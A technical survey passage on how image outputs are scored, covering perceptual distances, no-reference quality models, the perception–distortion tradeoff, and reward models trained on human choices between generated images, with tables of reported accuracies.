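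In the column for new camera views, where the task was to reproduce a real photograph from a given position, LPIPS did as well as anything else. When an output ought to match the reference in every respect, the aspects mostly agree and one number is enough. But if the instruction is to edit an image by replacing the background with an office, a good output must differ from the original in the background and match it in the face, and LPIPS cannot represent that.

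Wang and colleagues also compared the metrics on older tests without named aspects. On the votes LPIPS was built for, it scored 68.4% and TPIPS 67.3%. On NIGHTS, the collection behind DreamSim, LPIPS scored 76.4%, TPIPS 94.0% and DreamSim 96.2%. LPIPS is therefore still a decent measure of small distortions, but a poor measure of whether two different pictures resemble each other.

Naming the aspect in the prompt doesn't always isolate it. When prompted to compare the number of objects, TPIPS rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. It also needs much more compute than LPIPS. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a differentiable training signal but report no experiment that trained a generator on it, so it is not yet known whether it would be more reliable in that role than LPIPS was. Its prompts would also need care, because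 a generator rewarded only for matching the shape of a reference could use any colour.

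## Image quality without a reference, and its conflict with fidelity

Someone who enlarges an old family photograph has no sharper original to compare the result with. A no-reference quality score instead estimates how good an output looks from the output alone. It can be turned into a preference function in the same way as a distance, except that the output with the higher value is preferred.

A "good" image can be free of visible damage such as blur, noise or compression blocks, natural enough to pass for a real photograph, or attractive, which depends on light, colour, composition and subject. A sharp snapshot of a car park is undamaged and natural but dull. A glossy generated sunset with shadows falling towards the sun is undamaged and, to many people, attractive, but it isn't natural. Quality scores often mix these meanings because raters given a picture and a five-point scale decide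 for themselves what to count.

### How a quality model learns

NIQE, from 2013, needs no ratings at all. At each pixel it subtracts the average brightness of the neighbourhood and divides by the local contrast. In undamaged photographs the resulting values follow a characteristic bell-shaped curve, and blur or noise changes its shape. NIQE describes the shape in each patch with a list of numbers, and summarises the lists by their mean $\nu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over a set of good photographs. It does the same for the test image, and the score is the distance between the two summaries (lower is better):

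$$\mathrm{NIQE}(a) = \sqrt{(\nu - \nu_a)^\top \left(\frac{\Sigma + \Sigma_a}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu - \nu_a)} .$$

This measures naturalness, in a narrow statistical sense. BRISQUE, from 2012, starts from similar statistics but fits them to human ratings.

Later models learn their features as well. The simplest method trains a neural network to predict the known mean opinion scores of pictures. MUSIQ, from 2021, is trained this way. Q-Align, from 2023, trains a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to rate quality with one of five words from "bad" to "excellent". The score is the average of the five levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by the model's probability for each word. If the probabilities are 10% for "excellent", 60% for "good", 20% for "fair" and 10% for "poor", the score is 3.7.

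Since 2025, several models have written out their reasoning before giving a score, and developers train them by reinforcement learning. According to *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026), VisualQuality-R1 combines this approach with Thurstone's model, so it learns from how pictures rank by quality. *Q-DeepSight* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards closeness to the human rating. The reward is essentially $\exp(-k e)$, where $e$ is the squared error and $k$ rises from about 5 to 25 during training. An error of 0.3 points therefore receives a reward of 0.64 early on and 0.11 at the end.

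*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) points out that such a reward depends only on the score, not the reasoning. A plausible explanation is therefore no evidence that the model used it. Q-DeepSight can also zoom in on parts of an image. When its developers secretly distorted the close-ups, its rank correlation with human ratings on one collection fell from 0.942 to 0.927. They conclude that the close-ups are necessary, but the model kept most of its accuracy without reliable ones.

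Accuracy has improved a great deal overall. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *PreResQ-R1*, compared models on ten collections of rated images and report average rank correlations of 0.45 for NIQE, 0.63 for Q-Align and 0.77 for VisualQuality-R1. The average conceals a weakness that matters for training. Li, Tan and colleagues tested models trained on the same ordinary photographs, with these rank correlations:

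| Model | Ordinary photographs (KonIQ) | AI-generated images (AGIQA) | PIPAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSIQ | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Q-Align | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Q-DeepSight | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

PIPAL, which contains restored images, is the hardest of the three collections for every model. The best model does about as well on it as SSIM did in the test by Seidler and colleagues, although the two tests may have used different parts of PIPAL. A developer who trains a restoration program on one of these models' scores is therefore using the model on the kind of image it judges worst.

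Aesthetic predictors learn in the same way from a different question. NIMA, from 2018, predicts how photography enthusiasts would spread their ratings from 1 to 10. The organisation LAION built a popular predictor by fitting a small network to people's ratings, using features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Such a predictor estimates how much a particular group would like a picture. It receives no description and no original, so it can't register that a beautiful picture shows the wrong thing. (How such scores fail when a generator optimises them is a matter for a later section.)

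### One lost pixel

Making a restored picture look natural may require moving it further from the original. Suppose that damage has wiped out a pixel that was 0 or 1 with equal probability. As with the blurred edge described earlier, the middle value, 0.5, has the lowest expected squared error, 0.25. But no pixel in the undamaged images has that value, so anyone who knows this can always spot the repair. A random draw of 0 or 1, with equal probability, looks exactly like a real pixel. It is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5, twice that of the middle value.

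Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, turned this into a general result. An original image $X$ comes from the distribution $p_X$ of natural images. The program receives only a damaged version $Y$ and produces $\hat X$, possibly with some randomness. Distortion is the average $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)]$ for any measure $\Delta$ of the difference between two images. Realism is a property of the outputs as a collection, measured by a divergence $d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$ that equals zero when the outputs have the same distribution as natural images.

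One divergence, the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, measures how well an observer can tell restored images from real ones. If an image is equally likely to be real or restored, the best possible observer identifies it correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. The distance is 1 for the grey pixel, so the observer is always right, and 0 for the random draw, so the observer can only guess.

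The best realism available at a distortion of at most $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D .$$

Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, whatever the distortion measure, because a looser limit on distortion keeps every program that was already allowed and admits others, so the best divergence can only fall or stay the same. They also prove that the curve is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation is. This holds because a biased coin can choose, for each image, between the best programs for two limits $D_1$ and $D_2$. The distortion is then the weighted average of the two programs' distortions, the output distribution is the matching mixture, and the convexity of $d$ keeps the mixture's divergence at or below the weighted average of their divergences. For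 the lost pixel, the curve is the straight line $P(D) = 2 - 4D$ between $D = 0.25$ and $D = 0.5$.

A curve that never rises could still be flat at zero, which would mean there is no conflict. This can happen in special cases. Suppose the damage destroys information and only one program achieves the lowest distortion. Even if that program's outputs have the right distribution, Blau and Michaeli show that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images and damage can make that distribution wrong. If several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them has the wrong distribution. So a better distance cannot remove the problem, however well it matches human perception.

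With squared error, though, perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest achievable error, a loss of no more than 3 dB of PSNR. A program can always achieve perfect realism by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the damaged image, in proportion to their probability. The true original and the draw are then independent samples from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance, and the variance is the lowest error any program can reach.

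### What the theorem leaves open

The trade-off binds only at the boundary. A poor program can become more accurate and more realistic at once, and if the damage can be undone exactly, there is no conflict. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 programs for fourfold enlargement, using NIQE for realism and several distances for distortion. No program was near the corner where both would be excellent. Among programs close to that empty corner, those with lower distortion had worse NIQE scores, while further away the two could improve together. (The plot can't locate the boundary, because a better program might still fill part of the corner.)

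A more recent comparison by Li, Tan and colleagues shows the same change of sign in human preferences. They report how often each measure picks the enlargement that people preferred. Regression programs predict one safe answer and tend to blur the image, while generative programs invent detail. A-FINE, a measure from 2025, weighs closeness to a reference against naturalness.

| Measure | Regression outputs | Generative outputs | All comparisons |
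| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR | 80.1% | 41.7% | 34.7% |
| LPIPS | 82.0% | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 77.1% | 50.4% | 59.6% |
| Q-DeepSight | 88.5% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| A-FINE | 83.3% | 78.9% | 82.4% |

PSNR is a decent guide when comparing blurry outputs but is misleading when comparing realistic ones. Its overall figure is lower than the figure for either group, presumably because it also includes comparisons between the two kinds of program, where PSNR gives the blurry outputs higher scores.

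The severity of the conflict depends on the choice of distortion and divergence, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) also stresses. For example, two repairs of the lost pixel can have the same squared error of 0.3125 but rank differently under two divergences. The first outputs 0.25 or 0.75 at random. The second outputs 0.5 three times in four and otherwise draws 0 or 1. Under total variation, the second repair is more realistic because it sometimes produces a value that real pixels have, while the first never does. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far the output values would have to move to match the real ones. By that measure the first repair is better, with a distance of 0.25 against 0.43.

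The compromise at 0.25 and 0.75 is halfway between the grey pixel and the random draw. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) proves that this kind of blending is optimal in general for squared error and Wasserstein-2. But an observer who knows that real pixels are always 0 or 1 would still recognise the blended pixels as fake. Blau and Michaeli left open which divergence best matches human perception, so their theorem can't be used to predict which restored photograph a person will find more natural.

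Realism in the theorem also differs from a no-reference score because the score applies to one picture at a time. Suppose the lost pixel was 1 with probability 0.7, and the score is the log-probability of the value. Answering 1 every time gives the highest average score. Each repair looks fine, but the collection contains no zeros. Blau and Michaeli found something similar when they removed noise from pictures of handwritten digits, to which they had added about one blank image for every ten digits. A program that always chose the single most probable original returned more and more blanks as the noise increased, because the blank image was far more common than any particular picture of a digit.

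An alternative is to estimate the divergence itself. A generative adversarial network trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell outputs from real images, while the restoration program learns to produce outputs that the discriminator can't tell apart from them. Blau and Michaeli trained such a program on squared error plus $\lambda$ times a loss computed from the discriminator. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3 turned blurry, accurate restorations of digits into sharp, inaccurate ones. The theorem doesn't determine the right $\lambda$, which depends on the use, so a radiologist will want a different value from someone printing holiday pictures.

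### Training restoration programs on quality scores

Image restoration is a natural place to use quality scores as preferences, because a generative model can produce many plausible restorations of the same damaged picture and people's votes on them are expensive. In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues first checked seven scores against human choices between enlargements. The scores agreed with the majority on 77% to 83% of the test pairs, and MUSIQ agreed most often.

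The scores were much less reliable at detecting when enhancement had made a photograph worse. The researchers tested this on 1,270 sets of artificially enhanced photographs in which people had judged at least one version worse than the original. A score failed on a set if it ranked a worse version above one that people found about equal to the original. The best score failed on 45% of the sets, and MUSIQ failed on 95%. Some of the flaws may be impossible to recognise without seeing the original.

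Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues then trained enlargement networks to raise the MUSIQ score directly, and a regular pattern of artefacts covered the outputs. Limiting the training to a small set of added weights removed the pattern. Even with this limit, one network reached an average MUSIQ score of 70.8, which is suspicious because the best available target images it was supposed to imitate averaged 69.6. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) similarly reports that training on CLIP-IQA alone raised CLIP-IQA while most other quality measures got worse.

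A gentler approach uses scores only to choose between complete pictures. *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this without retraining. The method adds a little noise to a restored picture and uses diffusion models to remove it, producing several variants. It picks the best and worst variants by their average on three no-reference scores. A final round of denoising then pulls fine detail towards the best and away from the worst, while keeping the coarse structure close to the first restoration. Quality measures disagreed about the results for the outputs of three noise-removal programs. The chosen variants had better average MUSIQ and Q-Align scores than the rejected ones, but the rejected ones were more natural according to NIQE.

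### DP²O-SR

In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of reference-based and no-reference scores to train the generator itself. They started from two base enlargement models, a diffusion model with 0.8 billion parameters and a flow-matching model with 12 billion. They made shrunken, degraded copies of 30,000 good photographs and kept the originals for comparison. Each model then produced up to 64 enlargements of each degraded copy from different random noise.

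Three reference-based scores (LPIPS and the reference versions of TOPIQ and A-FINE) measure closeness to the original. Six no-reference scores, including MUSIQ and Q-Align, measure quality. For each score $\phi$, Wu and colleagues flip the sign where necessary so that higher is better, then stretch the values over the candidates for one picture to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\bar s^{\,\phi}_m = \frac{s^{\phi}_m - s^{\phi}_{\min}}{s^{\phi}_{\max} - s^{\phi}_{\min}}, \qquad R_m = \frac12 \cdot \frac13 \sum_{\phi \in \text{ref}} \bar s^{\,\phi}_m + \frac12 \cdot \frac16 \sum_{\phi \in \text{no-ref}} \bar s^{\,\phi}_m .$$

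The reward $R_m$ averages the fidelity and quality scores. A candidate with 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for fidelity receives 0.6, the same as one with 0.6 for both, so higher quality can offset lower fidelity. The stretching also discards absolute differences. Three candidates with LPIPS distances of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 receive 1, 0.5 and 0, just as they would if the distances were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

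The method then pairs each of the $N$ highest-scoring candidates with each of the $N$ lowest. The smaller model worked best with 8 from each end of 32 candidates, which makes 64 pairs per picture. The larger one worked best with 4 from each end of 64, which makes 16 pairs with a bigger contrast. The method gives more weight to pairs with a larger reward gap and to pictures whose candidates vary more, though this weighting only raised the final reward from 0.645 to 0.651. It trains the model on these pairs using a version of direct preference optimization for diffusion models, explained in a later section.

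The table gives the results on RealSR, a set of real photographs taken at different focal lengths. The reward did not include VisualQuality-R1 or NIMA.

| Score | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUSIQ | 70.4 → 73.2 | 69.6 → 72.8 |
| Q-Align | 3.65 → 4.02 | 3.65 → 4.15 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 4.08 → 4.21 | 4.02 → 4.32 |
| NIMA | 4.99 → 5.23 | 4.98 → 5.07 |
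| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.415 → 0.405 | 0.400 → 0.402 |
| TOPIQ with reference | 0.476 → 0.466 | 0.482 → 0.487 |
| PSNR | 23.6 → 22.5 | 23.6 → 23.5 |

The no-reference scores in the table all rose, including the two outside the reward. Fidelity hardly improved, although it made up half of the reward. For the smaller model, two of the three reference-based scores got worse on RealSR, the exception being the reference version of A-FINE. The no-reference scores may have improved more because the six in the reward mostly favour the same candidate, so their average separates the candidates more sharply than the average of three distances that rank them differently.

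Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of PSNR to the perception–distortion trade-off. That may be right for the smaller model, but the theorem doesn't show that the loss was unavoidable, because nobody knows how close these models were to the boundary. The larger model made similar gains in quality and lost only 0.1 dB.

In a human test, ten people per model looked at 20 scenes and chose the best high-quality version of each degraded picture. They preferred the trained model's output to the base model's in 67.5% of choices for the smaller model and 69.5% for the larger. On the scale used earlier, that is about 0.7 of a just-noticeable difference, a modest gain from a small panel. The participants saw the degraded input but never the original, so they could reject an enlargement that contradicted the input but couldn't detect invented detail that was compatible with it.

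### Human ratings at one remove

Wu and colleagues present their reward as a way to avoid costly human annotation. Nobody rated their 1.92 million training enlargements, but models such as MUSIQ and Q-Align learned from people's ratings of other pictures. People also shaped the signal in less visible ways. Li, Li and colleagues ran a human experiment to select their three scores. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues chose MUSIQ for its agreement with human votes, and Wu and colleagues decided to weight fidelity and quality equally. Even NIQE depends on someone's choice of good photographs.

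The signal therefore needs no new labels, but it still depends on human judgement. It carries over the original raters' tastes and the effects of the question they were asked, and it adds the errors of the network trained to imitate them. Those errors don't average out as careless votes in a large panel would, because a network that scores a certain false texture as detail will do so in every picture with that texture. Held-out scores offer limited protection, since VisualQuality-R1 and NIMA also learned from human ratings of images and may share the errors of the scores in the reward.

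A no-reference score can still replace human labels in training. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues compared two ways to choose target images. The first used people's labels of enhanced photographs as better, similar or worse. The second chose the version of each small patch with the highest MUSIQ score during training. Patch selection followed by restrained training on MUSIQ unsurprisingly beat the human labels on every no-reference score, but people in a user study also preferred its results. The human labels gave each whole image one of only three grades, which left room for a flawed score with finer grades to do better.

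Old ratings are least useful for questions the raters were never asked, such as whether an enlargement has changed the letters on a sign. *Hallucination Score* (2025) measures invented content separately, using a vision-language model to grade it against the original. Optimising against that model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers instead rewarded similarity to the original in meaning-sensitive network features, which reduced invented content without worsening the perceptual scores. For *VHA* (2026), researchers asked 200 participants to compare enlargements with the originals and rate changes in content from 1 to 5, ignoring differences that were only in sharpness or noise.

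## Scores trained on human choices between generated images

Suppose someone gives an image generator the prompt "a grey cat asleep on a piano beside a yellow umbrella". There is no original to compare the result with, and a no-reference score wouldn't penalise a missing umbrella. A human-preference score comes from a reward model that takes both the image and the prompt as input. The model is trained on people's choices between generated images, usually made from the same prompt.

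Each of those choices mixes faithfulness to the prompt, visual quality and taste. A viewer may have to weigh a missing umbrella against a cat with five legs or an ugly colour scheme, and the recorded choice doesn't show how they did it. The reward model learns an average of these trade-offs, for the people, prompts and images in its training data. (A later section asks whom such raters represent.)

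### Who chose, and between which images

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators hired through a data company and trained with written guidelines. The prompts, with four to nine images for each, came from DiffusionDB, a public archive of prompts that users had typed into an image generator. Annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images by preference. The guidelines explained how to settle conflicts between the criteria.

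Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app to collect people's choices between generated images. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Because users wrote the prompts themselves, they knew what they wanted even when the prompt didn't fully describe it. PickScore is the score trained on their choices.

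*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes HPSv2, for which contractors ranked images by overall preference, which could reflect both faithfulness and attractiveness. The researchers worried about the style words in users' prompts. In DiffusionDB, 28.5% of prompts contained "artstation", an art website, and 15% named the painter Greg Rutkowski. Some prompts also contradicted themselves, such as a request for a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as single plain sentences, which made the contractors' task clearer but moved the prompts away from what users type.

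| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose | Trained annotators | 4,375 app users | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers |
| Prompts | Other users' | Their own | Other users', rewritten, and photo captions |
| Images in training | DiffusionDB | Several Stable Diffusion models | Four generators and real photographs |
| Task | Rate, then rank 4–9 images | Pick one of two, or a tie | Rank four images |
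| Comparisons | 136,892 | 583,747 in training | 645,090 in training |
| Starting network | BLIP | CLIP | CLIP |

The number of comparisons can't be compared directly across datasets, because ranking four images produces six comparisons. The comparisons in the HPSv2 training set come from 107,515 separate rankings. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so these data would not show it if one person preferred image A to B, B to C, and C to A.

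### From choices to a number

PickScore keeps the structure of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. One network turns the prompt $x$ into a vector and another does the same for the image $y$. The score is their inner product times a learned constant $T$:

$$s(x,y) = T\, E_{\text{text}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(y) .$$

Training fits these scores to the users' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, counting a tie as half a win for each image. Kirstain and colleagues also gave less weight to each comparison from a frequently repeated prompt, so that a few popular prompts wouldn't dominate. HPSv2 is likewise a version of CLIP fine-tuned on pairs of images.

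ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model of images and text. BLIP combines features of the prompt and the image, and a small network turns them into a score. ImageReward learns from the ranked pairs with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. With the same training data, the BLIP version reached 65.1% accuracy and a CLIP version 63.0%. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%. *ImageReward* also reports rapid overfitting, which the researchers reduced by keeping 70% of BLIP's transformer layers fixed.

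*HPSv3* (2025) presents a later score that comes from a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. All four scores are pointwise.

### Accuracy beside the human figure

Accuracy here means how often the higher-scoring image is the one a person chose.

| Score | Accuracy on its own collection's held-out choices | Human figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 68.0% |
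| HPSv2 | 83.3% | about 78% |

The human figures don't all measure the same thing. For ImageReward, 65.3% is how often two annotators agreed, on a separate set of 40 prompts. For PickScore, friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict the app users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they point out that these people didn't know what the original user had in mind. The test also had only 500 examples, so the lead comes to about a dozen, which could easily be chance. (Ties earned partial credit, and a random baseline scored 56.8%.)

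The HPSv2 accuracy comes from a later test in *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The human figure is an average of the agreement rates that Wu, Hao and colleagues report for each pairing of image sources, weighted by how often the pairing occurs. As with LPIPS, exceeding such a figure doesn't mean that the score evaluates pictures better than people do.

HPSv2's 83% and ImageReward's 65% aren't directly comparable, because their test pairs differ in difficulty. HPSv2's test set pairs images from generators of very unequal quality. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 62% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. On the HPSv2 test set, ImageReward rises to 74% and PickScore to 80%. The lower figures are more relevant to preference training, which mostly compares images that one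 generator made from one prompt, and these are usually close in quality.

*HPSv3* reports 72.8% for its score on PickScore's test set, 85.4% on HPSv2's and 76.9% on its own. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that the same score reached 67.3% on PickScore's test set and 74.0% on HPSv3's. They also found that PickScore reached only 63.8% on its own test set. Small differences between results from different papers therefore mean little.

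The scores are much better at ranking whole generators than single images. HPSv3's ranking of generators has a rank correlation of 0.94 with people's, and ImageReward put six generators in the same order as its own researchers did. Averaging over hundreds of images cancels many of the errors on single images. This helps someone choosing between two generators, but a training algorithm that rewards individual images has to use the noisier single-image scores.

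The older scores do poorly on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a benchmark from late 2025 that developers of reward models commonly report in 2026. On its text-to-image part, Kao and colleagues measured accuracies of 53.0% for ImageReward, 54.6% for HPSv2, 57.4% for PickScore and 59.4% for HPSv3, compared with 50% for guessing. The first three were trained on images from generators available in 2023. A likely explanation is that newer generators rarely make the obvious mistakes those scores learned to detect, and that the remaining differences between images are in how well they match details of the prompt.

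### A striking picture without the umbrella

Return to the cat, the piano and the umbrella. Picture $a$ has dramatic light and a beautiful composition but no umbrella. Picture $b$ is flat and dull but contains everything. Suppose a reward model has learned to add up attractiveness and the share of requested objects, with twice the weight on attractiveness:

| | Attractiveness | Requested objects present | Score |
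| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture $a$ | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 2 × 0.9 + 0.67 = 2.47 |
| Picture $b$ | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 × 0.5 + 1.00 = 2.00 |

The gap is 0.47, so the model predicts that 61% of people would choose $a$. This could be an accurate forecast of what passers-by would pick, but it ranks the pictures wrongly for an umbrella seller. Picture $b$ would win only if the weight on the requested objects rose above 2.4. At that weight, the model might score a dull picture above one that lacked only a detail the user hardly cared about, so no fixed pair of weights suits both that user and the umbrella seller.

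Real scores make similar mistakes. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. Kao and colleagues show a generator trained on HPSv3 that received a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. Its picture contained a person nobody had asked for, and HPSv3 still gave it a high score. (What training does to such scores is the subject of a later section.)

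### One score per dimension

One remedy is to keep the ingredients separate. VisionReward breaks the judgement of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions, grouped into five dimensions such as alignment with the prompt and composition. Annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images, which gave about three million answers, and agreed with each other 89% of the time. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to give the same answers. The total score is a weighted count of the "yes" answers,

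$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is yes}],$$

and they fitted the weights to 44,000 human choices by logistic regression. This is again a Bradley–Terry model, but a reader can see which answers separated two images and how much each one counted. Adding up only the questions in one dimension gives a score for that dimension.

VisionReward supplies a pair for training only if one image is at least as good as the other in every dimension. It excludes the umbrella pair because $a$ is better on composition and $b$ on alignment. The generator therefore doesn't learn from this pair that good composition makes up for a missing object, but it also doesn't learn to include the umbrella.

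The separate questions barely changed accuracy on images. VisionReward scored 81.7% on HPSv2's test set, slightly below HPSv2 itself. On 500 new image pairs its own researchers collected, it reached 59.5% excluding ties, against 57.6% for PickScore, a difference of about ten pairs at most. Its advantage on longer videos was much larger, as a later section explains.

### Rubrics: fixed, learned or written for each case

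VisionReward is a rubric reward, which means it is computed from explicit questions about the output. Its questions are the same for every prompt. A developer can also have a general vision-language model answer such questions without retraining it. A model used this way is called a vision-language judge. The hard part is then finding questions whose answers predict what people choose.

AutoRubric-T2I learns the questions from 256 human choices. A vision-language model looks at each pair and its winner, explains the difference, and turns the explanation into general criteria. A judge then checks every image against each criterion $r_j$. The score for a criterion is the judge's probability of answering yes, and the reward is the weighted sum

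$$s(x,y) = \sum_j w_j \, P(\text{yes} \mid r_j, x, y) .$$

Let $\Delta s_j^{(i)}$ be the chosen image's score minus the rejected image's on criterion $j$, for pair $i$. The method finds the weights by minimising

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\Big(\sum_j w_j \, \Delta s_j^{(i)}\Big) .$$

The first part is a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant or useless criteria to zero, keeping the list short. The second part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The method then looks for pairs that the current list ranks wrongly and asks the model what the list is missing. It adds the new criteria and fits the weights again. It keeps only positive weights, because a negative weight would mean that satisfying the criterion made an image worse.

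The small number of human choices slightly understates how much training the method depends on. Kao and colleagues used an existing reward model to help select the 256 pairs, and the vision-language model that wrote the criteria had already been trained. HPSv3 is also still well ahead on its own test set, at 74.0% against 63.9% for learned rubrics with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open judge. Training directly on a very large number of choices still helps when the test resembles the training data.

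A learned list of criteria can include whether all the requested objects are present, but not details that matter only for a particular prompt, such as an umbrella. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnifiedReward-Flex, a model that adapts its criteria to the prompt. It compares two images under three fixed headings: meaning, visual quality and aesthetics. Under each heading it writes questions specific to the case, and it can add headings. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added a heading for narrative and interaction, since an image could show both figures attractively without conveying the story. The model then picks a winner under each heading and an overall winner.

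The researchers first trained the model on 45,000 example evaluations of image pairs, written by GPT-5.2. In a second stage, they sampled two of the model's own evaluations of the same pair and trained it towards the one that matched the human choice. If both matched, GPT-5.2 picked the one with better reasoning, and people checked its picks. Human votes therefore determined which verdicts counted as correct, while GPT-5.2 largely determined what counted as good reasoning. The model scored 69.2% on MMRB2, compared with 66.0% for its predecessor, which reasoned at length but followed a fixed checklist. Without the second stage, the new model scored 67.5%.

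### Why a pointwise judge often returns a tie

Pointwise grading often produces ties, and how they are counted can greatly change the reported accuracy. Kao and colleagues report the share of MMRB2 pairs that an uninstructed judge ranked correctly, the same figure with half a point for each tie, and the pairwise results. The other columns are calculated from the first two figures.

| Judge | Tied pairs | Ties count as wrong | Ties count half | Ties left out | Pairwise judging |
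| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 26.5% | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 36.6% | 62.1% | 74.7% | 70.8% |

Kao and colleagues stress that learned rubrics raised the small judge's accuracy from 26.5% to 62.5%, but most of that rise came from breaking ties. A coin toss on every tied pair would have given 58.0%, only 4.5 points lower than the result with rubrics. Leaving ties out of the score can instead overstate accuracy, because a judge might decide only the easy pairs.

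Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nine points when it compared the images side by side instead of grading them separately, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained just over one. Gemini, the stronger judge, seems to detect differences in a direct comparison that its separate grades are too coarse to show.

Further training can make the grades finer. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a pointwise judge that writes a rubric for the particular prompt and image, answers each question yes or no, and then gives a score. They first tried to sharpen the scores with a Bradley–Terry reward,

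$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{s^+ - s^- - m}{\tau}\right),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected images, $m$ is a margin and $\tau$ sets the steepness. The judge's scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. The formula explains why. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.88, a gap of 0.4 earns 0.98 and a gap of 0.8 earns 0.9997. The judge can always earn more by exaggerating, even when the order is already right. If every decent image ends up near the top, the scores can't separate two decent images.

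The replacement reward is 1 when a score for the preferred image exceeds the rejected image's average score by more than a small margin, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, a score for the rejected image receives a reward of 1 when it falls below the preferred image's average by more than that margin. A gap of 0.2 therefore receives the same reward as a gap of 0.8. Accuracy on MMRB2 rose from 65.8% to 67.9%, excluding ties.

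### Order consistency

Pairwise judges have a different weakness, which is that their answer can depend on which image comes first. A judge's order consistency is the share of pairs on which it picks the same image in both orders. A judge that always picks the first image has an order consistency of zero.

Developers often test in both orders and average the accuracy. Let $c$ be the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders, $w$ the share it gets wrong in both, and $i$ the share on which its answer flips. Each flipped pair is right once and wrong once, so

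$$\text{average accuracy} = c + \tfrac12 i, \qquad \text{order consistency} = 1 - i .$$

Since the three shares add up to 1, an average accuracy of $A$ determines only the difference $c - w = 2A - 1$. At 60% accuracy, one judge could be right on 60% of pairs and wrong on 40%, in both orders. Another could be right on 20% of pairs in both orders and pick the first image on the remaining 80%, where its choices show no usable preference.

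The second judge may be the better one to train on if a developer queries it in both orders and discards the pairs where its verdict flips. Every remaining label is then correct, whereas two in five labels from the first judge are wrong. A developer who queries the second judge only once can't tell its real verdicts from position effects.

Wang, Zang and colleagues randomize the order of the two images when they test pairwise models, so a model that favours the first image doesn't benefit if the data tends to list the better one first. The expected accuracy is the same as from testing both orders and averaging the results. Like that average, it doesn't show whether a model changes its choice when the images are swapped.

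### Twenty-four scores or 276 comparisons

Many training methods generate a group of images from one prompt and reward each according to how it compares with the rest. Pairwise judging then becomes expensive: a group of 24 images needs 276 comparisons, or 552 in both orders, instead of 24 scores. Each comparison also involves two images, and a judge that reasons in writing takes longer still. UnifiedReward-Flex turns its verdicts into a reward by counting wins. In a group of $G$ images, image $i$ receives

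$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,] .$$

Wang, Zang and colleagues kept the groups small when they trained an image generator this way. With 9 images per prompt, each group needed 36 comparisons.

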